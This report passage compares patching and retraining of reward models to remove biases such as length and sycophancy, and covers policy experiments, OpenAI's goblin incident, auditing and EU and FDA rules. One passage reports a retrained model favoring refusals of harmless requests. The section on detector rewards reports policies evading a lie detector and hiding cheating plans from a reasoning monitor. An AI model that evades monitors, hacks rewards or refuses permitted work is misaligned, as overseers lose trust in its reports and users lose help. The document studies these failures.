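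When both cues mislead, the total rises from −3 to −1, so the hardest pictures come closer to being classified correctly. Alavi proves that in this model, accuracy on the worst group of pictures never falls as training covers more shortcuts. Training doesn't need to cover all of them, because the classifier is right on every group once the car outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined. In simulations, 98.4 percent of the predicted losses on individual groups occurred, compared with 35 percent when only half the training examples were edited.

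This outlook is more hopeful than the one for reward models, because correcting the strongest bias first can only help the worst case. But while an image classifier doesn't change the pictures people give it, a policy changes its responses to suit the corrected reward, so no fixed set of groups covers what it will write. Even for classifiers, the review *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that testing for known shortcuts doesn't show whether a model has learned meaningful features.

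### Whether the argument applies to retraining

Replacing a patch with retraining doesn't avoid the problem, because the edited pictures in Alavi's model and the methods that Li and colleagues studied both involve training. The impossibility proof also applies to retraining, since its comparison of an original reward with a corrected one doesn't depend on the correction being a subtraction. A reward model retrained to give the same scores as the corrected reward would produce the same four outcomes with the same four policies.

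Retraining counts as a single-axis correction if it targets one feature and reduces the reward's reliance on it. Examples are ODIN's separate length head, training on pairs that differ only in length, and training on preference data balanced for length. RRM fits only loosely, because it targets everything about a response that doesn't depend on the prompt. He and colleagues fine-tune against six discovered biases, which is a correction along several axes. Correcting more features leaves fewer for a policy to exploit, but Lamparth and colleagues stress that the policy's own responses still need to be tested.

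Lamparth and colleagues' impossibility proof doesn't carry over directly to methods that change the data or loss in DPO, which has no separate reward model to correct, but they expect the same blind spot. The test that compares two policies still works, since it doesn't matter how the developer produced them.

Stored responses did reveal a side effect in one retraining study in the survey. Wang, Donoway and Murfet reweighted preference pairs to improve a reward model's results on RM-Bench, then retrained the model. Accuracy on one safety split fell by 44 points, apparently because the new model favored short refusals of harmless requests. The benchmark happened to include a split that exposed the change.

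Retraining has an advantage when the new data include the current policy's responses, as in Wolf and colleagues' repeated rounds, because this brings the audit distribution closer to the policy-induced distribution. Dynalize gets a similar benefit by reading responses during training. The theory doesn't cover a safety classifier that only blocks text, since no policy trains against it, but it does cover one that supplies a reward.

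### What the recommended tests would cost

Lamparth and colleagues advise developers to test a correction with at least two starting policies from different model families, using best-of-N selection or a short run of reinforcement learning. Developers should track length, confidence and sycophancy, along with true quality and the spread of the scores. The first three are a sensible minimum because they are linked. In one dataset, eight language models wrote 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After adjusting for model and prompt, answers that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a correction that penalizes length could favor sycophantic answers.

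Almost any developer can run best-of-N. With two policies, 500 prompts and 64 responses per prompt, the developer generates 64,000 responses once and rescores them for every new correction. Always picking the highest-scoring response only roughly imitates training. Sampling from the 64 with probability proportional to exp(r/β) imitates it more closely, and converges to the theoretical best policy as the number of responses grows.

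Reinforcement learning takes more compute. Two policies, two rewards and four seeds make 16 runs, compared with 12 in the length-penalty experiment, and each further correction adds eight. This is manageable for a policy of three billion parameters, since Lamparth and colleagues needed no more than one graphics processor at a time. Precise estimates are harder to get. At λ = 8, the 95 percent interval for TriviaQA accuracy ran from 29 to 52 percent. With 1,000 questions per run, the choice of questions explains only about three points in either direction, so most of the uncertainty comes from differences between runs. Halving the width of the interval would take about 16 seeds instead of four.

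Measuring quality could cost more than the computing. TriviaQA has answer keys, but advice and fiction don't, and a language model judging them may share the reward model's biases. A small test policy is also an imperfect substitute for a large one, because the theorem's four cases differ only in the starting policy. A correction that works with two small policies can still fail with the model the developer plans to release, so the developer has to continue the same measurements while training that model.

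## How much bias policies learn from a patched reward

To measure how much bias a policy learns from a patched reward, researchers have to compare the policy before training with one trained on the original reward and one trained on the patched reward. If B is the average amount of a bias in a policy's responses, such as their length, then

remaining share = (B_patched − B_start) / (B_original − B_start).

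A share of 100 percent means the patch made no difference, and a share of 0 percent means training no longer added any of the bias. If the share is negative, the policy ended with less of the bias than it started with, which may be an improvement or an overcorrection.

How much bias a policy learns from a patched reward may depend on optimization pressure, which is how far optimization can move responses from what the policy would normally write. Best-of-N selection applies the least pressure, DPO more, and reinforcement learning the most, because the policy keeps generating new responses during training.

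### Choosing the best of many answers

In the best-of-64 test by Fein and colleagues, the length edit cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.10 to 0.04. We can use this correlation to estimate roughly how the edit would affect the answers users get. If scores and lengths follow bell curves with correlation ρ, the best of 64 answers is on average about 2.3ρ standard deviations longer than a typical one. The edit reduces that difference from 0.24 to 0.08 standard deviations, so about a third of the effect remains.

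The share varies widely between reward models.

| Reward model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Remaining share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | 18% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | 65% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | 49% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | 47% |

A low share doesn't guarantee better choices. AllenAI-Llama-8B was the only model whose choices got worse, even though the edit removed most of its small bias towards short answers.

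On maths problems the average remaining share of the bias was only 9 percent, but almost all of the original bias was in DeBERTa, the oldest and weakest of the five models. Its correlation went from 0.297 to −0.005, while the other four started between −0.03 and 0.03. The edit raised the accuracy of DeBERTa's chosen answers from 32.8 to 36.4 percent. Accuracy for the other models changed by at most 0.2 points, so the average gain came entirely from DeBERTa.

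Liu and colleagues made selection stricter by increasing the number of candidates. They used RM-Mistral, with and without BiasReducer's edits, to choose among 16, 64 or 256 answers from two policies. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether each chosen answer was unnecessarily verbose.

| Policy | Reward | Words, N = 16 / 64 / 256 | Verbose (%), N = 16 / 64 / 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 246 / 253 / 265 | 65 / 64 / 65 |
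| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 221 / 220 / 228 | 55 / 55 / 59 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 263 / 263 / 267 | 70 / 72 / 74 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 225 / 218 / 225 | 57 / 57 / 62 |

Answers selected with the edited reward model were 10 to 17 percent shorter, and the judge never rated their average quality lower. But even with the edit, increasing the number of candidates from 16 to 256 raised the share of verbose answers by four or five percentage points, so some of the preference for verbosity seems to have remained. How much remained is unknown because Liu and colleagues didn't report the average length of all the candidates.

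### Training on preference pairs

Two teams tested length corrections with DPO, using nearly the same procedure. The policies, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, had already generated five responses to each of about 60,000 instructions. A reward model, with or without a length correction, then picked the training pairs from these responses.

Huang and colleagues found that their length regression raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from about 41 to 51 percent for Llama and from about 63 to 70 percent for Gemma. Without the correction, training lengthened the answers by 437 to 844 characters. With it, the two Llama policies' answers ended up about 100 characters shorter than before training, a decrease equal to 23 percent of the uncorrected growth. For Gemma, 33 percent of the growth remained with one reward model and 44 percent with the other. Subtracting only 80 percent of the estimated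 bias kept the Llama answers much closer to their original length, with 4 and 14 percent of the growth remaining, and lowered the win rate by only about a point.

Shinoda and colleagues also reported raw win rates, which include any advantage from length. They tested the regression, a fixed length penalty and their own neuron edit.

| Policy | Reward model | Correction | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Characters | Remaining share of growth |
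|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GRM | None | 37.5 | 47.5 | 2,193 | 100% |
| Llama | GRM | Length penalty | 44.5 | 40.2 | 1,571 | −176% |
| Llama | GRM | Regression | 39.8 | 47.6 | 2,119 | 67% |
| Llama | GRM | Neuron edit | 41.9 | 50.1 | 2,201 | 104% |
| Llama | FsfairX | None | 37.8 | 49.7 | 2,368 | 100% |
| Llama | FsfairX | Length penalty | 44.0 | 46.9 | 1,881 | −22% |
| Llama | FsfairX | Regression | 43.1 | 47.1 | 1,929 | −10% |
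| Llama | FsfairX | Neuron edit | 39.5 | 51.2 | 2,345 | 94% |
| Gemma | GRM | None | 58.8 | 57.2 | 1,779 | 100% |
| Gemma | GRM | Length penalty | 61.5 | 50.0 | 1,400 | −39% |
| Gemma | GRM | Regression | 59.9 | 55.6 | 1,659 | 56% |
| Gemma | GRM | Neuron edit | 59.2 | 56.6 | 1,739 | 85% |
| Gemma | FsfairX | None | 55.3 | 58.6 | 1,931 | 100% |
| Gemma | FsfairX | Length penalty | 61.0 | 54.6 | 1,611 | 25% |
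| Gemma | FsfairX | Regression | 60.6 | 51.3 | 1,522 | 4% |
| Gemma | FsfairX | Neuron edit | 57.8 | 60.5 | 1,923 | 98% |

Both length corrections raised the length-controlled win rate every time. The penalty also lowered the raw win rate every time, and the regression lowered it in three cases out of four. It's hard to say which rate better reflects quality. The judge favors long answers, so a good short answer can lose a raw comparison unfairly. But a long answer sometimes wins because it covers more, and the length-controlled rate can remove that advantage too. The MT-Bench scores, which GPT-4o assigned on a scale from 1 to 10, don't resolve this because they were mixed. The regression raised the score by 0.13 points in one case and lowered it by 0.11 to 0.20 in the others.

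The neuron edit raised both win rates in three of the four cases, but it left 85 to 104 percent of the growth in length. The improvement in those policies therefore did not come from removing length bias.

The remaining shares are imprecise. Both teams trained Gemma with FsfairX and the full regression, and the share was 33 percent in one experiment and 4 percent in the other. In Huang and colleagues' tests of the same pair, raising the correction from 20 to 40 percent of the estimated bias made the answers 249 characters longer, though a stronger correction should shorten them. Differences between training runs can evidently be as large as the effect of a patch.

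The training pairs explain some of the growth. FsfairX preferred the longer response in 63 percent of the pairs where lengths differed. After the regression, it did so in only 42 percent, and the policies ended close to their original length. Shinoda and colleagues also used a much larger reward model, INF, without any correction. It preferred the longer response 51 percent of the time, close to an even split, but the Llama policy trained on its choices still wrote answers 12 percent longer than before, and the Gemma policy 27 percent longer. The preference percentages don't measure how much longer the preferred responses were, and earlier studies found that DPO itself tends to lengthen answers. A developer who wants a policy to keep its original length may therefore need a correction that seems too strong, one that makes the reward model prefer the shorter response in more than half of the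 training pairs.

One result looks like bias substitution. Gemma used an average of 0.42 exclamation marks per MT-Bench answer before training, 0.50 after training on GRM's original scores, 0.62 after training with the regression, and 0.66 after training with the length penalty. But the increase with the corrections may be due to chance, because both made GRM slightly less likely to give the higher score to the response with more exclamation marks, and the effect didn't appear with FsfairX.

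### Reinforcement learning with an edited reward

Liu and colleagues also used GRPO to train the two policies from their best-of-N test. For each policy, they did one run with RM-Mistral's original head and one with the head BiasReducer had edited, keeping everything else the same. After the policies had trained for 80 rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 judged their answers to 100 new prompts.

| Policy | Measure | Before training | Original reward | Edited reward | Remaining share |
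|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Words | 274 | 331 | 285 | 19% |
| Qwen3-4B | Verbose answers (%) | 53 | 74 | 58 | 24% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic answers (%) | 6 | 8 | 4 | −100% |
| Qwen3-4B | Quality (1–10) | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.53 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Words | 301 | 318 | 291 | −59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Verbose answers (%) | 66 | 70 | 55 | −275% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Sycophantic answers (%) | 6 | 11 | 3 | −60% |
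| Llama-3.2-3B | Quality (1–10) | 3.85 | 4.02 | 4.01 | – |

Qwen3-4B's answers grew by 57 words under the original reward and by 11 under the edited one, so 19 percent of the growth remained. The Llama policy ended below its starting point on all three biases. Its percentages look extreme because the original reward had added only 17 words and four points of verbosity. Two thirds of its answers were verbose before training, so a fall to 55 percent is probably an improvement. Quality was the same with either reward.

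These are the most encouraging results for patching in these experiments, but the samples are small. Qwen3-4B's remaining verbosity is a difference of five answers in 100, which could easily be chance, and the sycophancy rates are based on only three to 11 answers. The 16-point difference between Qwen3-4B's two trained versions is better evidence that the edit helped.

The remaining share also covers only the biases the researchers measured. The judge's instructions covered unsupported confidence too, but Liu and colleagues reported only verbosity and sycophancy. That omission matters because confidence rose when Lamparth and colleagues trained a policy with a length penalty. Lamparth's runs were also longer, at 600 steps, and the 80 rounds in Liu's may be too few for a policy to find a reward's less obvious faults. The same judge rated every answer, so any bias it shares with the reward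 model would go unnoticed.

Even a perfect patch may leave some growth, because good answers are sometimes longer. Suppose a reward gives quality a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.5, both features have a standard deviation of one, and their correlation is 0.3. At the start of training, the pressure towards longer answers is proportional to the covariance between length and reward:

0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.8.

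Removing the weight on length leaves a pressure of 0.3, or 38 percent of the original, even though the reward no longer favors length for its own sake. With GRPO, 47 percent would remain, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which the patch also reduces. A developer who strengthened the patch until no pressure remained would be penalizing length.

None of these experiments compares a patch with retraining. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned reward models as baselines for their benchmark tests but didn't train policies on them. The nearest figures come from Beigi and colleagues, who retrained a reward model on responses from their Hacker. By the same calculation, 21 percent of the growth in length remained, as did 27 percent of the growth in sycophancy and 54 percent of the growth in gamed coding tests. The length figure is close to BiasReducer's 19 percent, but the policies, prompts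 and original biases differed. HARVE's developers didn't test any policies, so nobody knows how much of its 21-point gain on targeted flaws would carry over to a policy.

### Correcting the reward after the policy has learned

Patching a reward model doesn't change a policy that has already trained on it. Further training on the patched reward may not help much either. In the formula for the best policy, which weights the reference policy's probabilities by exp(r/β), a reward that is indifferent to a habit leaves the habit as common as it was in the reference policy. If the reference is the already trained policy and 60 percent of its answers contain a stock phrase, about 60 percent still will after training on a neutral reward. Bringing that down to 10 percent takes an active penalty of

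β · ln[(0.6 / 0.4) / (0.1 / 0.9)] ≈ 2.6β.

The same penalty would be too strong for a new policy that used the phrase in 10 percent of its answers, because it would cut that rate to below 1 percent. Repairing an old policy and training a new one may therefore require different rewards.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the effects of a small fault in one reward persisted after it was corrected. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch and "gremlin" by 52 percent, but the increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

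The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that mentions of goblins were concentrated in "Nerdy", a personality ChatGPT users could choose that told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The system prompt only partly explained this. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality wasn't meant to favor creatures, but it scored the outputs that mentioned them higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets staff checked.

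Training applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as creature words became more common in responses with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from Nerdy training to the model's general behavior. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given responses, could then reinforce the habit, because the model's own outputs were reused as examples and some of them mentioned goblins. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

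OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward from training and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even excluding GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses. Employees noticed these mentions as soon as they tested the model in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to the developer prompt, the text Codex gives the model before a user's request.

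The instruction patches the policy's behavior without changing its weights. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblin references. The company didn't report a version of GPT-5.5 trained with clean data or without the faulty reward, so outsiders can't tell how much the data and the reward each contributed to the habit. By the time a developer corrects a reward, the bias may already be in the policy's weights and in data that the policy wrote for its successors. OpenAI could replace the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 with an earlier version, but a model that inherits a habit from its training data may have no earlier version without the habit.

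### Using a detector's verdict as a reward

Developers can also try to keep a bias out of a policy by adding a classifier's output to the reward, but the policy may learn to evade the classifier instead.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, examined when this happens. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicted information in the prompt. They trained a lie detector on a language model's internal activations for 5 percent of the examples, then used its output to help label preferences for the rest. A truthful answer scored 1 point, a lie the detector caught scored −1, and a lie it missed scored 2. Missed lies scored highest to represent human annotators who prefer a pleasing answer when they don't notice it is a lie.

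If the detector catches a share p of lies, the average lie is worth

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p.

That is less than the truth is worth once p exceeds one third. But a policy can learn what the detector misses, as in Wong and colleagues' coding experiments, and each undetected lie is worth twice as much as the truth.

One deciding factor was how much the policy could explore. Some policies trained with GRPO learned to evade the detector and gave deceptive answers more than 85 percent of the time. With DPO, which allows less exploration, the rate stayed below 25 percent at realistic levels of detector accuracy. The other factors were the detector's accuracy and the penalty for moving away from the reference model. GRPO also produced honest policies when either was high enough.

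Cundy and Gleave describe two earlier studies that fit this pattern. Papadatos and Freedman added a sycophancy detector to a reward used for best-of-N selection, which involves no exploration, and sycophancy fell. Baker and colleagues used reinforcement learning to penalize a model whenever a monitor reading its written reasoning detected plans to cheat. The model changed its reasoning so that the monitor no longer detected such plans.

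The pattern also applies when people write the rules. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained policies on simulated regulations and added a rule against each loophole a policy found, but the policies kept finding new loopholes.

A developer who uses a detector this way can set a stricter threshold to catch more lies. But in Cundy and Gleave's setup, each flagged answer went to a more careful and expensive annotator, so a stricter threshold meant more human work. Strengthening the penalty for diverging from the reference model costs less, but it helps only if that model is honest. If the reference model already lies, the penalty would help preserve the lying. Their reference model came from Llama models that Meta had already trained to be honest, and they warn that results may differ with another starting point.

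## Whether others can check what was changed

OpenAI's staff could trace ChatGPT's references to goblins to a faulty reward because they had the training outputs, the rewards and the earlier models. Outsiders rarely have any of these. A customer, researcher or regulator who wants to check a fix may need to know what the developer changed, how the change affects the model's judgments, and how to reproduce or undo it.

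### Finding, reproducing and undoing a change

An edit to the reward head is easy to find. In a reward model whose hidden state has 4,096 entries, the head takes up about eight kilobytes, and an auditor with the old and new files can subtract one head from the other. If the developer removed several directions with the same strength α, as HARVE does, the difference is

d = w_old − w_new = αPw_old,

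where P is the projection onto those directions. The auditor can then work out the strength from the two heads alone:

α = (d·d) / (w_old·d).

An auditor can't tell which directions the developer removed from the difference between the old and new heads alone. Suppose the old head is (1, 1, 1), with weights on length, formatting and quality. Removing the length and formatting directions together leaves (0, 0, 1), but so does removing the single direction (0.71, 0.71, 0). The auditor needs the list of directions and the examples used to find them to learn which faults the edit was meant to fix.

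The developer should also save the original head. At α = 1, the edited head has no weight left along the removed directions, so no one can calculate the old weight from it.

Retraining can change all eight billion weights of a typical reward model, and comparing the 16-gigabyte files from before and after shows little more than that they differ. The training data is more informative. Anyone reading the targeted pairs that He and colleagues used to fine-tune RM-Mistral could notice that precise statements of uncertainty appear only in the worse answers, and could object before testing the model. A reader could not spot such a problem by looking at a patch made of 4,096 numbers. But outsiders can check training data only if the developer releases it. For example, the counseling preferences behind Dynalize are private.

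Patches are easier to reproduce than retraining. Another team with the same model and examples can recalculate an averaged direction and should get almost the same vector. Retraining on the same data in a different random order produces a somewhat different model, so outsiders can check whether they get similar results but can't use matching weights as a test. Developers can easily undo either fix if they kept the old version, but this doesn't reverse its effect on policies already trained on the corrected reward.

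### Calculating what a change does

Because the head is linear, editing its weights changes a response's score by exactly (w_new − w_old)·h, where h is the response's hidden state. An auditor with saved hidden states can therefore list every comparison the edit reverses, without running the model again. After retraining, the auditor can produce the same kind of list but has to run both the old and new models, which takes more compute. Neither list covers what a policy will write after training on the new scores, so an auditor can't certify a fix using a static test set.

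The effect of changes to earlier layers is harder to predict. Nadaf measured how much each of 64 components contributed to a reward model's preference, then swapped each component's activations between the better and worse responses to see how much the score changed. A component's contribution was a poor guide to the effect of swapping it. The average rank correlation between the two was −0.26 for a Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM. For one pair of responses scored by the Skywork model, a component in the last layer contributed the most, 5.6 points, but swapping its activations had almost no effect, while swapping those of a component in the first layer changed the score by 30.3 points.

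Nadaf tested only three pairs per model, so the exact correlations mean little, but the mismatch has a plausible cause. Later layers can compensate for the loss of one component but can't recover information the first layer never passed on. An auditor should therefore test an early-layer edit by running the model with and without it.

### What an edit's label tells an auditor

Liu and colleagues describe HARVE as interpretable, and each of its directions comes from pairs with one known kind of flaw, such as an invented legal authority. To see what else the directions contain, they compared them with their general style direction, which they estimated from long and short answers. Across eight reward models, the cosine with the style direction averaged 0.40 and ranged from 0.17 to 0.65. The square of a cosine is the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other, which is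 16 percent for a cosine of 0.40 and 42 percent for 0.65.

The style direction doesn't seem to capture only length. The difference between paired answers along this direction had an average correlation of only 0.20 with their difference in token count, so Liu and colleagues conclude that HARVE removes a broader group of stylistic features. But the benchmark's makers had kept the two answers in each pair nearly equal in length, with the flawed answer only eight tokens longer on average. A direction that tracks length closely across ordinary answers could still correlate weakly with such small differences.

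An auditor can conclude that HARVE's directions overlap with style far more than chance would explain, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. The measurements don't show that the rest of a direction represents only the named flaw.

BiasReducer names each edit, and Liu and colleagues tested how well the names fit. On held-out pairs, the encoder output named for an attribute had an average correlation of 0.55 with a measurement of that attribute. When they trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder and matched each attribute to its best-fitting feature afterwards, the average was 0.26. Squared, these correlations suggest that the measurement accounts for about 30 percent of the variation in a named output and 7 percent in an ordinary feature. The sycophancy measurement is a simple calculation on the text, so an output that matches it well may still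 not match what a person would call flattery.

The names are more reliable about direction. When the researchers deliberately increased or reduced an attribute in a rewrite, the output named for it moved the expected way 99 percent of the time. They made no rewrites for hedging, so this check doesn't cover it.

Even an accurate name describes only the output, not the edit. The edit changes the head's weight along the direction in which the hidden state varies with that output, and this direction can include anything that tends to accompany the named attribute in ordinary answers. More accurate names also don't always lead to better edits. In GRM-3B, the ordinary autoencoder's features matched their attributes about half as well as BiasReducer's outputs did, but a single edit based on them gained 9.1 points on RM-Bench Hard, compared with 4.0 for BiasReducer. Averaged over five reward models,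 BiasReducer's edits gained more.

Nadaf's results show that a direction's label can be misleading. Nadaf found directions for six concepts in the Skywork model, and the reward head gave all six a positive weight. It rewarded both confidence (cosine 0.26) and hedging (0.25), even though they are near opposites. The most likely reason is that the directions share some other feature that the head rewards. The direction for agreement had the highest cosine, 0.34, and Nadaf suggests it as a candidate for removal. But in a test with two pairs, the same model gave sycophantic wording much lower scores. A developer who removed the direction might record the edit as a fix for sycophancy, even though the model already penalized it.

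### Fixes outside the model file

A developer can save an edited reward head in the model file, so anyone who downloads the model gets the fix. Calibration layers and thresholds usually sit in the code that runs the model, and SteerRM needs a separate autoencoder every time it scores a response. If the developer releases only the model file, outsiders get the model without these corrections.

OpenAI's instruction against goblins is a documented example of a fix outside the weights. Users can start Codex without the instruction and compare the model's behavior with and without it.

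A benchmark score may also come from a different version than the one in use, and readers might not be able to tell from the score alone. For example, an overall RM-Bench score of 71.3 percent would fit FsfairX with or without the length regression. Separate scores for the Easy and Hard splits would show which version was tested.

A list of edits can be incomplete too. BiasReducer's bank of edits doesn't describe the model in use, because which edits are used, and how strongly, depends on the dataset. An auditor also needs to know which edits the developer applied, in what order and at what final strength, because overlapping edits can partly undo each other.

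Developers have published some useful information about classifier updates, but no single account is complete. Sangfor's researchers reported each version's scores on old and new threats but not how much ordinary traffic it blocked. Anthropic's researchers reported refusals of real traffic but changed several parts of the system at once. Changes are easiest to see in a classifier that reads its policy as text, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, because anyone can compare two versions of the policy, though they still have to test whether the model follows the new wording.

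### European rules on modified systems

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to pass a conformity assessment before sale, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that wasn't foreseen in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The modified system then counts as a new one and needs a new assessment. Recital 128 makes an exception for systems that keep learning after release, if the provider determined the changes in advance and had them assessed.

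This definition doesn't distinguish between patching and retraining. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper on how to apply the rules, gives the example of an employer that adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off in a candidate-ranking tool. The risks may change even though the code and training data stay the same. Routine retraining on newer data can be just as hard to classify. CERRE recommends that official guidance cover changes to safeguards, including new filter settings, replaced guardrails and different safety thresholds.

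In another of CERRE's examples, an imaginary hospital uses one system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and a second system that sets its alarms based on that estimate. The maker of the first system recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, so the update probably doesn't count as a substantial modification. But the alarms may become less accurate, even though nobody changed the second system. Similarly, editing a reward head can disrupt a threshold chosen for the old scores.

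The rules on substantial modification therefore apply to a safety classifier if it is part of a high-risk system. They apply to reward models only indirectly, because a reward model normally stays with the developer. Correcting one matters under these rules once the developer uses the corrected model to train a new policy and puts that policy into a high-risk system. Most chatbots fall outside these rules, and CERRE notes that general-purpose systems usually have no original assessment to compare a change with. A company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes its provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS.

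The high-risk rules also don't apply yet. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, which could give developers a reason to prefer small patches.

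A newer rule affects safety classifiers more directly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban, which took effect in full on 2 December 2026, also covers systems not designed for this purpose if they could foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. The regulation lists prompt guardrails and content classifiers among the possible safeguards. Providers must correct misuse that they observe or that others report, and may do so by patching or retraining.

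The same regulation lets the AI Office, the EU's central AI regulator, order access to certain systems, demand explanations and make companies keep relevant records. These systems include most that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office could therefore examine the history of a chatbot's safety classifier, but the developer doesn't have to publish that history. Companies that supply a guardrail for someone else's high-risk system will have to agree in writing what information and technical access they provide. This requirement doesn't apply to components published under an open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose models.

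### American rules for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices get approval for future updates in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, says a plan should contain the intended modifications, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that a manufacturer can then make the covered updates without a new application for each one. Some other modifications still need a new application.

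The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) applies to medical device software, so it could cover a classifier built into a device, but not the reward models and safety classifiers behind ordinary chatbots. The plan's format would suit both patching and retraining, because a developer has to choose the tests before seeing the results.

### A minimum record

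The FDA's plans describe the change, the tests and the expected effects, which are part of a useful public record. Another part is the known limitations and failure modes, which the amended AI Act requires a system's original provider to share with a company that becomes its new provider. The reward-model studies supply more technical details. BiasReducer's developers identify the exact released version of each model they edited. HARVE's developers used separate examples to find the directions, choose the strength and test the result. They also published scores for each model, which let readers see that some models got slightly worse on untargeted flaws.

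| What to record | Patch | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Exact version, with any earlier patches | Exact version, with any earlier patches |
| Reason for the change | The fault, with examples | The fault, with examples |
| The change itself | Old and new heads or the added code, with the directions, strengths and order of edits | Training data, labelling instructions, settings and the share of older data |
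| Where the fix is | Model file, serving code or threshold | Name of the new version and any threshold reset with it |
| Tests | Chosen in advance, with corrected and newly wrong judgments counted separately | The same tests and counts |
| Effect on a policy | Responses from policies trained on the old and new rewards | The same comparison |
| Known limitations | Biases left in place and prompts not tested | Biases left in place and prompts not tested |
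| How to undo it | Saved original, and a list of policies trained on each version | Saved earlier model, and the same list |

No policy is trained against a safety classifier that only blocks text, so its record should instead include the share of harmless traffic it blocks before and after the change. Developers who can't publish private conversations or preference data could show them to an independent auditor, and the AI Office can already appoint outside auditors for the systems it supervises.
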